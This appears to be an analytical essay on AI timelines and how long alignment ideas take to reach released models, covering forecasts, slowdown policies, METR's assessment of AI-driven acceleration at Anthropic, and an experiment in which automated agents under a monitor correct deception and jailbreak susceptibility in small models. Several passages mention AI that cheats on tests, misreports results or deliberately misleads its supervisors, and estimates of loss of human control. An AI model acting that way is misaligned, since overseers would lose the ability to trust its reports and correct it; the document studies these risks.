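Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

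The largest forecasting error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although the proof has not yet been formally validated. By contrast, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

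AI company leaders instead predicted progress too early, but Todd thinks only slightly. Assuming that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives them a worse record. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, and the four misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and five is a tiny sample.

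The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, the year they considered most likely, though their medians were later. At the end of 2025, the group pushed its dates back. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Kokotajlo now expected "around 2030" and that the new model put superintelligence in 2034. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that by April 2026 he had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI agents had improved at coding faster than he expected. The November update then brought the group's dates forward again. Forecasts that move by years within twelve months should come with wide uncertainty, even when the latest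 one rests on better evidence.

The AI milestones forecast on Metaculus have hardly got closer as time has passed, as with a memoryless deadline, where the expected wait stays the same however long one has already waited. In December 2024, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026, about two years away. In July 2026 it was still about two years away. For the general AI system, the median in February 2025 was April 2030, about five years away. A March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki gives September 2032, six and a half years away.

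These dates moved later even as AI beat forecasts on mathematics and coding, perhaps because AI has improved unevenly and doesn't reach a milestone with several tests until it passes all of them. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says they underestimated AI on software tasks whose results are easy to check. AI can handle tasks of this kind that are about 20 times longer than those it handles on METR's standard test; the forecaster had expected four times. The ordinary tasks it can handle inside AI companies are shorter than those on METR's test. Mathematics benchmarks contain only problems whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how close AI is to running a research programme.

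A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts raised a related objection to how the AI Futures Project graded its scenario. An early grading put overall progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace, but most of that score came from measures such as benchmarks and data centres. The speed-up that AI gave researchers had reached only 17 percent of the prediction. A reply pointed out that AI company revenue, which is harder to dismiss, has since overtaken the scenario. In August the AI Futures Project estimated the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent of the prediction. If METR's new figure is right, the speed-up is now five months ahead of the scenario, which makes that part of the objection much weaker.

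Other sceptics doubt the dates more generally. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called the *AI 2027* narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He also dismissed a 2025 forecast of the recent progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as "pure fantasy", but that forecast turned out to be roughly right. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 into testable claims, works out what progress they would require along the way, and concludes that the forecast is unlikely to come true. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 not far below 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

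Nobody has a proven record of forecasting over the decades that the longer forecasts cover. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. That is good evidence of skill over months, but little evidence on whether a median of 2047 is any better than 2037 or 2067. We can check the short forecasts much sooner, and the recent record gives no reason to dismiss them for predicting early dates. It seems best to calculate the chance of a payoff separately under a short, a middle and a long forecast.

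### Which date is the real deadline

The deadline for a better alignment method is the last moment at which it could still change the outcome. Mowshowitz distinguishes several dates that people mix up, including when AI gains a particular capability, when AI takes over AI research, and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference. The last is closest to the deadline that matters for alignment, but nobody could reliably observe it, let alone forecast it, so forecasters date capabilities instead.

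TED-AI is the capability closest to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, since AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks could do the work of human scientists. But SAR, which comes earlier, could matter more. Once AI researchers can replace human ones, they will help build their successors, which may inherit any misaligned goals. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align SAR, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would be extremely dangerous. If they are right, alignment ideas need to be ready by the time SAR arrives.

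New alignment ideas may even need to be ready before SAR exists. A developer has to choose its main training method before a long training run starts, and it may use the finished model internally before releasing it. Anthropic, for example, began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. If SAR arrives in September 2027 and its developer chooses the training method six months earlier, an idea that changes the main training run has to be ready by March 2027.

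The cost of an earlier cutoff is easy to calculate for an exponential deadline. If the training method is fixed g years before the milestone, the chance that it isn't already too late is e^(−g/M). If it isn't, the memoryless wait starts afresh, so the single-idea chance is

e^(−g/M) × M/(M + m)

If the mean lag is 6.8 years and companies settle their training methods half a year before the milestone, the chance falls from 19 to 14 percent when M is 1.6 years, and from 57 to 54 percent when M is 9 years. Half a year is only an illustration, since companies don't publish when they settle their methods.

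Some ideas can still be used if they miss this cutoff. A company can add constitutional classifiers after training and use sparse autoencoders before and after release. Developers can also change the later, shorter stages of training after the main run. Work done after the milestone may be useful too, especially if AI systems can be trusted to do it. The milestone therefore seems the better default deadline, with the earlier cutoff applying only to ideas that need a new kind of main training run.

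The deadline may also depend on alignment, though the model treats the two as independent. In August, Halstead suggested that AI systems' poor judgement and alignment might delay the Automated Coder milestone. A company can't hand its software over to AI that cheats on its tests or misreports results. If so, the milestone would tend to come only after at least those problems were solved, and ideas that address them would have better odds than the formula gives. The odds wouldn't improve for ideas that address problems that only appear later, or misalignment that a capable system hides well enough to be useful.

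### What a deliberate slowdown would add

Almost all of these forecasts could turn out too early if companies or governments chose to slow down. With an exponential lag, the chance that a pending idea misses a deadline τ years away is e^(−τ/m). If the deadline moves back by Δ years and research continues as before, this becomes e^(−(τ + Δ)/m), so the chance of failure is multiplied by

e^(−Δ/m)

The factor is the same for every τ, so it also applies when the deadline is uncertain, whatever the shape of the forecast. One extra year cuts the chance of failure by 28 percent if the mean lag is three years, and by 14 percent if it is the fitted 6.8 years. With the fitted lag, the extra year raises the chance of success from 19 to 30 percent if M is 1.6 years, but only from 57 to 63 percent if M is 9 years.

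An extra year helps ideas not yet proposed more than it helps existing ones, because it also gives people time to propose more of them. With a mean lag of 6.8 years, moving the deadline from exactly two years away to exactly three more than doubles the expected number of payoffs from new ideas, from 0.27λ to 0.57λ.

How much a slowdown helps depends on what researchers can do during it. Gan describes four options that the AI Futures Project has proposed:

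- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all computing going to customers.
- Minimum shares of computing for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent.
- A rule that companies may only use models at least nine months old for AI research.
- A cap on each company's existential risk, for example 1 percent a month, which outside assessors would enforce.

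The first option would leave safety researchers without dedicated computing. Gan assumes that they would then learn at half the usual speed, for instance by studying models already in use. If ideas also matured at half speed, a one-year pause would count as six months and cut a pending idea's chance of failure by 7 percent instead of 14. In Gan's model, moving the freed computing to safety research would raise the rate of learning to 2.16 times the usual, but ideas that are waiting for better models or more researchers might not mature any faster. A pause on new releases could also postpone payoffs, since an idea counts as having paid off only once it reaches a released model.

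Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that slowing down could give alignment research and testing an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A country that wants to keep its lead can therefore delay for about a year, which is much less than the fitted lag.

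Gan's model makes a year of delay look much more valuable. Its calibration, which reuses the AI Futures Project's judgments, puts the chance of an irreversible loss of human control at 75 percent if development runs at full speed from an Automated Coder to TED-AI. Outside risk assessments and government caps reduce that to about 40 percent. Gan treats these measures as a twelve-month pause at the start and calculates that, to account for the improvement, each month of safety research at the usual share of computing must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. A pending idea's chance of failure would fall that fast only if the mean lag were about one year.

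The two rates measure different things, and the 8.3 percent is only as reliable as the judgments behind it. If the regime reduced the chance of catastrophe to 60 percent instead of 40, the same formula would give 3.6 percent a month. The starting figure of 75 percent is also high. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

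Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on danger of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies and a delay of no more than a year. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet both limits. One policy meets both if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. It puts all computing into safety research for a year, then repeats the original development path a year late. Because computing keeps growing, repeating the path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, which leaves the rest for more safety research. At the 69 percent minimum, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

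The timing of a slowdown also matters in Gan's model, whereas an extra year helps a pending idea equally at any point before the deadline. Three quarters of the danger in the full-speed scenario falls in the last three of its 18 months. A pause near the start builds up knowledge that protects against all of it. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little later danger is left to reduce. The best time to start a pause moves to about month 9 if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early on becomes obsolete.

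A slowdown also has to include the companies that would otherwise reach the milestone first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses the same model with several competing companies. In it, cutting capability research from 50 to 25 percent of computing delays TED-AI by only four months, from 18 to about 22, because computing keeps growing. A common rule chosen to serve the companies' joint interests would delay it to 69 months. The extra 51 months would cut a pending idea's chance of failure by almost half, even with a mean lag of 6.8 years. One company slowing down alone achieves much less, since its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't change when TED-AI arrives in this model.

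## What happens when lags shrink and AI speeds up both sides

The fitted mean lag of 6.8 years comes from work that people did mostly without AI. Some of the recent speed-up is only apparent, because slow recent ideas are still missing from the record. But future ideas could reach released models much sooner, because AI agents already do some alignment research and will probably do more. They also do research that brings transformative AI closer, so the lag and the time left could shrink together.

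### Three assumptions about future lags

In this illustration, the mean time left (M) is two years and the mean lag (m) is three. If lags stay constant, a useful idea proposed today has a 2/(2 + 3), or 40 percent, chance of paying off in time.

Alternatively, lags might halve every two years, so an idea proposed two years from now would have a mean lag of 1.5 years. If each idea keeps the pace of the year it was proposed, today's idea still has a 40 percent chance of paying off in time. That chance rises to 49 percent if pending ideas speed up too.

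A lag could also have a compressible part, which better tools shorten, and a fixed floor. In the table below, the floor is half a year, and the compressible part averages three years now and halves every two years.

| Assumption | Proposed now | Proposed in two years, if the deadline hasn't passed | Proposed in two years, as seen from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Lag halves every two years, new ideas only | 40% | 57% | 21% |
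| Lag halves every two years, pending ideas too | 49% | 63% | 23% |
| Half-year floor, the rest halves every two years, new ideas only | 31% | 45% | 16% |

The last column is much lower because there is only a 37 percent chance that the deadline will still be ahead in two years. An idea that waits for the shorter lag has a 57 percent chance of paying off if there is still time, so its overall chance is 0.37 × 0.57, or about 21 percent.

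### When waiting for better tools pays

Some people in AI safety would wait anyway. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes the view that most of the useful work will happen at "crunch time" and that today's work is therefore marginal. The philosopher Toby Ord gave another reason in a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project. People who start early may work on the wrong problem, because distant problems are hard to see clearly, or do by hand what later tools would make easy. He found it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

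Scientists who run large computer simulations face a similar choice between starting now and waiting for a faster computer. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues) assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months and that a group buys one computer and keeps it. Under these assumptions, waiting gets a calculation finished sooner only if it would take more than 26 months on today's computer. For a 41-month calculation, the best plan is to wait a year, which saves about three months overall. *Simulations* (2012) finds the same threshold for a race between a group that starts now and one that waits.

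Neither calculation includes a deadline. For an alignment idea, waiting w years while the lag halves every h years gives

chance as seen from today = e^(−w/M) × M/(M + m × 2^(−w/h))

A short wait raises this chance only if h is less than 0.69 × Mm/(M + m). With M = 2 years and m = 3 years, lags would have to halve in under ten months. If the deadline is very far away, the condition becomes h < 0.69m, which is the rule Gottbrath and colleagues found (18 months divided by 0.69 is 26 months). But if lags halve every 18 months and the mean time left is under 26 months, waiting never helps, however long the lag is.

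Waiting can help slightly when there is more time. Suppose M is 9 years, as in the Metaculus forecast for a general AI system, m is 6.8 years, and lags halve every two years. The best wait is then about 16 months, which raises the chance from 57 to 58 percent.

Even this small gain disappears if pending ideas also benefit from better tools. A group that has bought a computer is stuck with it, but researchers can switch to new tools while developing an idea, so an idea proposed early gets a head start and all the later improvements. Ord has a different reason for waiting, which is to learn which work is useful. The model leaves this out because it only considers useful ideas. His argument seems weaker when the mean time left is two years, because there is little time to learn more before acting.

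### When both sides speed up equally

Now suppose that AI makes alignment research a times as fast and general AI progress b times as fast. The mean lag falls to m/a and the mean time left falls to M/b, so

chance of paying off in time = (M/b)/(M/b + m/a) = M/(M + m·b/a)

The chance depends on the speed-ups only through their ratio, r = b/a, where b is the speed-up in alignment research and a is the speed-up in general progress. If both become ten times as fast, r is 1 and the chance stays the same, which is 40 percent with M = 2 and m = 3. With the same M and m, the chance rises to 57 percent if alignment research speeds up twice as much as general progress. It falls to 25 percent if alignment research speeds up half as much, and to 6 percent if it speeds up a tenth as much.

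If AI speeds up alignment research and general AI progress equally, the probability that an idea pays off before transformative AI does not change. This holds for any pair of distributions, not just exponential ones. Suppose an idea needs 30 units of research progress and transformative AI needs 40. If AI doubles the rate of progress, both arrive in half the time and the idea still comes first. The order is also preserved for every other combination of lag and deadline, so the probability stays the same. The rate can vary over time, provided that it always changes by the same factor for both.

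The number of payoffs also stays the same if new ideas arrive *a* times as fast. With λ = 0.1, M = 10 and m = 3, the expected number of payoffs from ideas not yet proposed is 0.77 whether both sides run at normal or double speed. But if AI speeds up the development of ideas and not their discovery, doubling the speed of both sides halves the number to 0.38, because people have half as long to propose ideas.

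Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, made this point about progress in general, arguing that speeding everything up changes how soon we arrive but not where. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* adds the condition that the end point must also depend on progress. An asteroid would arrive on the same date however fast research went, whereas transformative AI is brought about by research. If an outside event set the deadline instead, the chance would be M/(M + m/a), and faster research would always help.

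Many existing forecasts already include the speed-up b, so dividing their M by b would count it twice. The AI Futures Project, for example, moved its dates earlier largely because AI seemed to be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. With such a forecast, only the lag needs adjusting. If M is 1.6 years and m is 6.8, doubling the speed of alignment research raises the chance from 19 to 32 percent. That increase reflects only the faster alignment research, not the net effect of AI assistance, because faster general progress has already shortened M.

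### Will the two speed-ups be equal?

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week of thought and comes with a warning to take it lightly.

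If alignment research speeds up later than general progress, the result could be nearly as bad as if it never sped up at all. If general progress becomes ten times as fast today and alignment research catches up in two years, then with M = 2 and m = 3 the chance is still only 6 percent, because the deadline will almost certainly have passed before then.

Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about automation in *Can we safely automate alignment research* but accepts much of the concern. One commenter argued that a company can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, while people have to judge alignment and may get it wrong. A company can also recover from a failed attempt at a more capable model, but perhaps not from a failed attempt at alignment. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

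There are also reasons to expect the ratio r to be below 1. If capabilities depend mostly on building more data centres, extra AI researchers won't speed them up much, while alignment research could still benefit. If companies divide their AI researchers between the two fields in the same proportion as their human staff, both workforces grow by the same factor, and r depends on how well each field uses the extra labour. Moving more AI researchers to alignment would lower r.

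### The part that AI can't shorten

Equal speed-ups no longer cancel if part of the lag always takes the same time. Let f be this fixed floor in years, and let m now be the mean of only the compressible part. The deadline has to stay ahead for f years, which has probability e^(−f·b/M), and the idea must then win the usual memoryless race:

chance of paying off in time = e^(−f·b/M) × M/(M + m·b/a)

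With f = 0.5, M = 2 and m = 3, the chance is 31 percent before any speed-up. Doubling both speeds lowers it to 24 percent, because the half-year floor then takes up a larger share of the time left. The second factor stays at 0.40.

| Speed-up of both sides | No floor | Floor of 0.1 years | Floor of 0.5 years | Floor of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 38% | 31% | 24% |
| 2 times | 40% | 36% | 24% | 15% |
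| 5 times | 40% | 31% | 11% | 3% |
| 10 times | 40% | 24% | 3% | 0.3% |

Even a floor of about five weeks becomes important when progress is ten times as fast.

Alignment research can partly make up for a floor by speeding up more than general progress does. In the half-year case, if general progress doubles in speed, the compressible part of alignment work must become 3.2 times as fast to keep the chance at 31 percent. If general progress becomes five times as fast, the chance falls to 29 percent even if the compressible part takes no time.

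A floor also means that the whole process speeds up by less than its compressible part. Making that part ten times as fast reduces the mean lag from 3.5 years to 0.8, so the whole process is only 4.4 times as fast. A measured speed-up of one stage is therefore not an estimate of *a* for the whole lag.

Transformative AI may also need a minimum time that nothing can shorten. If this floor is lower than the one for alignment, the floors affect the chance only through their difference. Suppose the floor is three months for transformative AI and six months for alignment, with the same M and m for the compressible parts. Doubling both speeds then lowers the chance from 35 to 31 percent. If the floors are equal, the speed-ups cancel again.

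### Which stages AI can shorten

The size of the floor depends on what happens during the lag. A new training method usually has to go through five stages: formulating the idea, testing it, scaling it up to larger models, training it into a model for release, and checking that it works.

AI agents can generate many ideas at once, but copies of the same model may keep proposing similar ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr might have developed quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied. Persuading people can also take time. In its first two years, human feedback was held back mainly because researchers thought it impractical. AI agents might remove such doubts with a quick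 demonstration, but someone still has to decide to commit staff time and compute to the idea.

Testing is easier to speed up because agents can run many experiments side by side. Some steps in each experiment still have to wait for earlier ones, and Trammell points out that more computing allows more experiments without making any single one faster. Faster chips would shorten each experiment. Researchers also have to choose experiments that don't repeat each other, and learn from the results before choosing more. AI agents have an advantage here because they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off improvement, after which coordination could again limit how many agents are useful at once.

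Scaling up an idea depends partly on which models exist. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments, found a method that still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Some ideas, perhaps including debate and iterated amplification, need a more capable model before anyone can tell whether they work. Faster general AI progress makes that model arrive sooner, so it shortens this wait by the same factor as the time left before transformative AI. If an idea's whole lag is waiting for better models, r is 1 whatever happens to alignment research.

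Training time looks like the most obvious limit on how short the lags can get. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a leading model took about three months to train. But if a new algorithm makes training twice as efficient, developers can train an equally capable model in half the time, provided they can split the work across enough chips. Some ideas, such as constitutional classifiers, don't need a new main training run.

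Training time also slows progress in AI capabilities. In Forethought's theoretical estimate, software has to double in quality about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, or six times if developers must also shorten their training runs. Acceleration then takes about 20 percent longer. The delay is larger if AI research is automated suddenly, before runs have become shorter. In a simple spreadsheet model with 100-day runs, a runaway rise in software quality takes about 16 months instead of five. Since new capabilities and new alignment methods may both have to wait for training runs, much of this delay probably gives neither side an advantage.

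Checking is harder to speed up, and alignment needs more of it. Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can test with experiments or formal proofs from conceptual research, which they can judge mostly by thinking about it. He expects the first kind to be safer to automate. Automated experiments could then improve the methods for checking conceptual work, for instance by studying how AI systems behave on tasks that humans can't judge. He also suggests that human review need not delay everything, because the research could continue while people read it and intervene only if they find a problem.

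Critics in the discussion doubted that checking would be so easy. A person can often confirm a flaw that an AI system points out, but can't easily confirm that the system is right when it says a paper has no flaws. Current models make this worse by telling users what they want to hear. Carlsmith replied that training AI to do capabilities research or biology would run into similar problems, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. But he made an exception for AI systems that deliberately mislead their supervisors. A company that suspects this has to check the research more slowly, at a time when general progress may be fastest.

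### Research that has to happen in sequence

Some alignment researchers think the minimum lag is far longer than a few months. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether a slower economy would help researchers build "friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people. He expected this work to need more mathematics and insight than unfriendly AI, which others could build by combining many separate pieces with plenty of computing power. He therefore thought that adding researchers would speed up unfriendly AI more. He would have preferred forecasts of unfriendly AI in 2055 to forecasts of it in 2035.

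In a later toy model of this argument, aligning a general AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If general AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years sooner, success is impossible, even if the research that brought it forward also completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

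Supporters point to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, both of which seem to have required years of rethinking basic concepts. They add that a field sometimes has to train a new generation on flawed concepts before anyone finds better ones. Three rounds of that would be very hard to fit into five years.

The toy model has a sharp cutoff because it assumes the deadline is known exactly. If the deadline is instead exponentially distributed, the chance of having at least 25 years is 38 percent with a mean of 26 years and 35 percent with a mean of 24. Losing two years therefore lowers the chance by about 3 percentage points, far less than in the toy model. With a forecast concentrated around 26 years, the drop would be somewhere between these two cases.

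In the discussion of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, one commenter replied to Yudkowsky that if a slower economy slowed work on friendly and unfriendly AI in proportion, it would merely delay both. This is the cancellation argument, and it works only if sequential research slows down too. Another commenter thought that chip development was more likely than safety research to be limited by sequential steps, because chip development already had plenty of money, while safety research had so few people that adding more should still help.

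*Economic growth and parallelization of work* makes a more basic objection. Growth that makes each researcher more productive should help research that is hard to divide, because one person can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done separately. The same applies to AI. Thinking that takes 25 years at human speed would still take 25 years with a million copies working at that speed, but a single system that thinks ten times as fast could finish it in two and a half. Thinking therefore belongs in the floor only if AI adds researchers without making each of them faster or better. Steps that depend on experiments or human judgement may not shrink as much.

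Others reject the premise that alignment needs a complete theory. Practical methods might be enough if they stay slightly ahead of capabilities and each generation of aligned AI helps align the next. Such engineering work is easier to divide. Defenders of the sequential argument answer that alignment isn't yet a well-defined engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. A reply to *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* says that Christiano also appears to reject the claim that safety research is harder to divide. Ord counted the need for sequential work as a reason to start early, but was less certain of it than of his other reasons. The business examples he knew of suggested that such work needs a couple of years at most.

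The toy model covers alignment as a whole, for which a floor of decades is possible. Past cases suggest a much shorter floor for a single idea that reduces the resources needed for safety. Constitutional AI and constitutional classifiers each went from publication to a released model in under four months, so their floors after publication were also under four months. But both already worked when Anthropic published them. An untested proposal could have a floor of several years if its conceptual work has to happen in sequence.

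## How much AI systems speed up alignment research so far

AI assistance makes a new alignment idea more likely to pay off in time only if it speeds up alignment research enough to make up for faster general AI progress. METR has estimated how much general progress has sped up at one company, Anthropic. There seems to be no comparable estimate for alignment research. The best evidence there comes from experiments in which AI agents try to correct specific faults in language models.

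### General progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes what four researchers found at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and staff surveys. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they also interviewed about 15 employees.

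The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as it did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the last year brought roughly as much progress as two earlier years.

The estimate changes with the choice of models and method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
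|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

Anthropic had published the figure of 1.7 in the safety report on its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the change to a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. The newer models don't fit that explanation, but outsiders can't test them.

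METR also has doubts about its baseline, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 20 percent higher than the baseline, the speed-up would be 1.6 instead of 1.9. The index also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. But METR says 1.9 could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated the models' real-world effects.

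### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

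The speed-up b should include only the part due to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80 percent share of that is about 0.7, so b is about 1.7 for Anthropic. METR's plausible range for the pace, 1.3 to 3 times, gives a b of about 1.2 to 2.6 if the 80 percent share holds throughout. These figures compare today's assistance with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI already helped a little.

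Estimates for individual researchers and programmers vary much more. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa is a METR researcher but was giving a personal opinion, which some colleagues reject.

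In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Measured effects have been smaller. In an early 2025 experiment, open-source developers took 19 percent longer with AI than without it. A follow-up by METR (2026) estimated that the original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and that newly recruited developers took 4 percent less. Neither estimate rules out zero effect. The true effect could also be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

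Alignment researchers can use the same coding agents, so they have presumably become faster too. But their own estimates of the speedup would not give a reliable value for *a*. At Anthropic, people reported a twelvefold gain while the company's progress became about twice as fast.

### How far outsiders can check the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that its researchers disagree about how to interpret what they saw. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues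 that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Still, METR contradicted Anthropic's August statement that its models had not yet reached the level at which AI doubles the pace of progress. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

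Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, as long as AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic based this decision on its overall pace and its expectations of future models, and that a day earlier it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic and METR roughly agree on the pace, but both judgements rest largely on data from inside Anthropic.

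### AI agents that correct alignment failures

The most detailed evidence on alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They built automated alignment researchers (AARs) from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to correct in small open models (about two to seven billion parameters). The failures include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), making unsupported claims, giving in to jailbreaks and revealing private information.

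Five AARs worked on each failure at the same time. They first received a survey of the published research, which other agents had written. Each then went through the same cycle again and again:

1. Propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, which rejects forbidden shortcuts such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
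3. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result where the other AARs can read it.

A run lasted up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

The researchers scored methods for fixing each failure on three to five benchmarks. The AARs knew the names of these benchmarks and the model's starting results but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the starting result and a perfect result a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 40 percent of the gap on one and 10 percent on the other would score 20 percent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero, which makes it hard to succeed by exploiting a single benchmark. The researchers also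 disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The researchers kept another benchmark for each failure entirely secret. On all ten of these benchmarks, the AARs' top-scoring method beat the untrained model. If the methods had no real effect, each would have about an even chance of doing so, and all ten would succeed about one time in a thousand. Beating an untrained model is a low bar, but the improvements also held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held up under Petri too, an auditing tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations. In longer, week-long runs, teams of 12 AARs reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

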